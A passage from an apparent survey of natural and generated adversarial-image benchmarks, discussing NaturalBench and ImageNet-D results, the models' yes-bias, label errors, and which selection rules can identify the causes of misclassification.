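| Chance | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 |

The last column makes the gap look larger than it is on single questions. If o3's four answers were independent, it would get all four right $0.861^4 \approx 55\%$ of the time, which is almost exactly its score. So a gap of 11 points per answer becomes 37 points per group. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

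Many of the errors occur because models tend to give the same answer for both images, usually "yes". To measure this, the builders shifted the threshold between the two answers for each group so that a model had to give each answer exactly twice. The share of groups in which GPT-4o got all four answers right rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The rule also makes guessing easier, but with six possible ways to arrange the answers, chance is still only 16.7%. This suggests that GPT-4o often had the information to tell the photographs apart but favored one answer, which is a different kind of error from labeling a school bus as a snowplow.

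Guo suggests checking NaturalBench's answer key in the same way as ImageNet-Hard's labels. People match the key on 97.5% of single answers, so only a few percent of it can be wrong, unless people's answers repeat the errors in the key.

### Generated images and the word "natural"

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate test images of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% on ImageNet, so odd backgrounds, textures or materials alone seldom caused errors. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 all misclassified.

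Graduate students and 679 crowd workers checked the rest. An image could stay in the set if a worker recognised the object or thought it could be used as one of its kind. The final set has 4,835 images, more than three quarters of them with unusual backgrounds. CLIP labels a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket".

ResNet-101 scores 12.6% on ImageNet-D, and a CLIP model that wasn't used to select the images scores 21.9%. Four other models chose between only two options, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked most likely, so guessing would give 50%. LLaVA scores 49.7% in this format, LLaVA-NeXT 64.8%, and MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 both 72.0%. LLaVA scores only 36.3% on objects of unusual material, so it must be biased toward CLIP's wrong answer there, perhaps because it uses a CLIP network to process images.

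Zhang and colleagues compared their generated images with ordinary ImageNet images that the same four models get wrong. The real images were harder, and the CLIP model that scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D got only 11.1% of them right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated failures transfer about as well as natural ones. However, wrong labels probably made the real images look harder than they were. When Guo applied the four-model rule to ImageNet's validation images, 41.4% of the images it selected had a wrong label.

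Under Collins and colleagues' definition, these are unconstrained adversarial examples rather than natural ones, because they are not photographs. They differ from NatADiff's images, which are made by using a classifier to steer the generator towards a wrong class. Stable Diffusion drew the plunger without a classifier, and the models' errors were used only to decide whether to keep the picture.

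A picture of a bench in a pool can show that a network mistakes the setting for the object, whether the picture is generated or photographed. But a generated picture can't show how often the network would encounter such a bench, and it may also test the network's familiarity with generated pictures. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on generated pictures that the four models had classified correctly, its score rose by 19 points on ImageNet-D but by less than 5 on the real photographs of ObjectNet.

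*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, uses ImageNet-A for its natural adversarial examples and, as a separate test, RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached to them. The RTA-100 photographs are unaltered but contrived, because someone wrote the wrong name on a label and stuck it to the object to fool a model.

### Which selection rules can identify a cause

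The datasets differ in what they record about the error and in whether they include a comparison:

| Dataset | Errors needed for selection | Comparison available |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard | Any wrong class, in all 324 views | None |
| NAO | Any false detection above 80% confidence | None |
| Spurious ImageNet | The class that goes with the feature, from two of four classifiers | Test photographs of that class |
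| NaturalBench | Mismatched captions, from CLIP and BLIP-2 | The same question about a second photograph |
| ImageNet-D | Any wrong class, from four models | The same kind of object in other settings |

ImageNet-Hard and NAO include images that models get wrong for any reason, such as blur, odd angles or misleading features (or, in ImageNet-Hard, wrong labels). Finding the cause takes a further experiment, such as the one in which Lau and colleagues changed the backgrounds. NaturalBench can show that a model fails to use the difference between two photographs, but a wrong "yes" doesn't identify a class whose features might have caused the error.

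Only Spurious ImageNet requires the error to match a feature identified beforehand. If a classifier labels feeders without birds "hummingbird" but labels other garden objects something else, the feeder is very likely the cause. The benchmark's coverage is limited, because the method finds only features that one network had learned and that a person could recognise in ten sets of pictures.

ImageNet-D could support a similar conclusion without that restriction, because its unfiltered pool shows the same kinds of object on badminton courts and in hundreds of other places. If a model tends to label plungers, ladles and backpacks as tennis rackets on the court and nowhere else, the court is causing the errors. Zhang and colleagues report the pool's overall accuracy but not which wrong labels went with which backgrounds.
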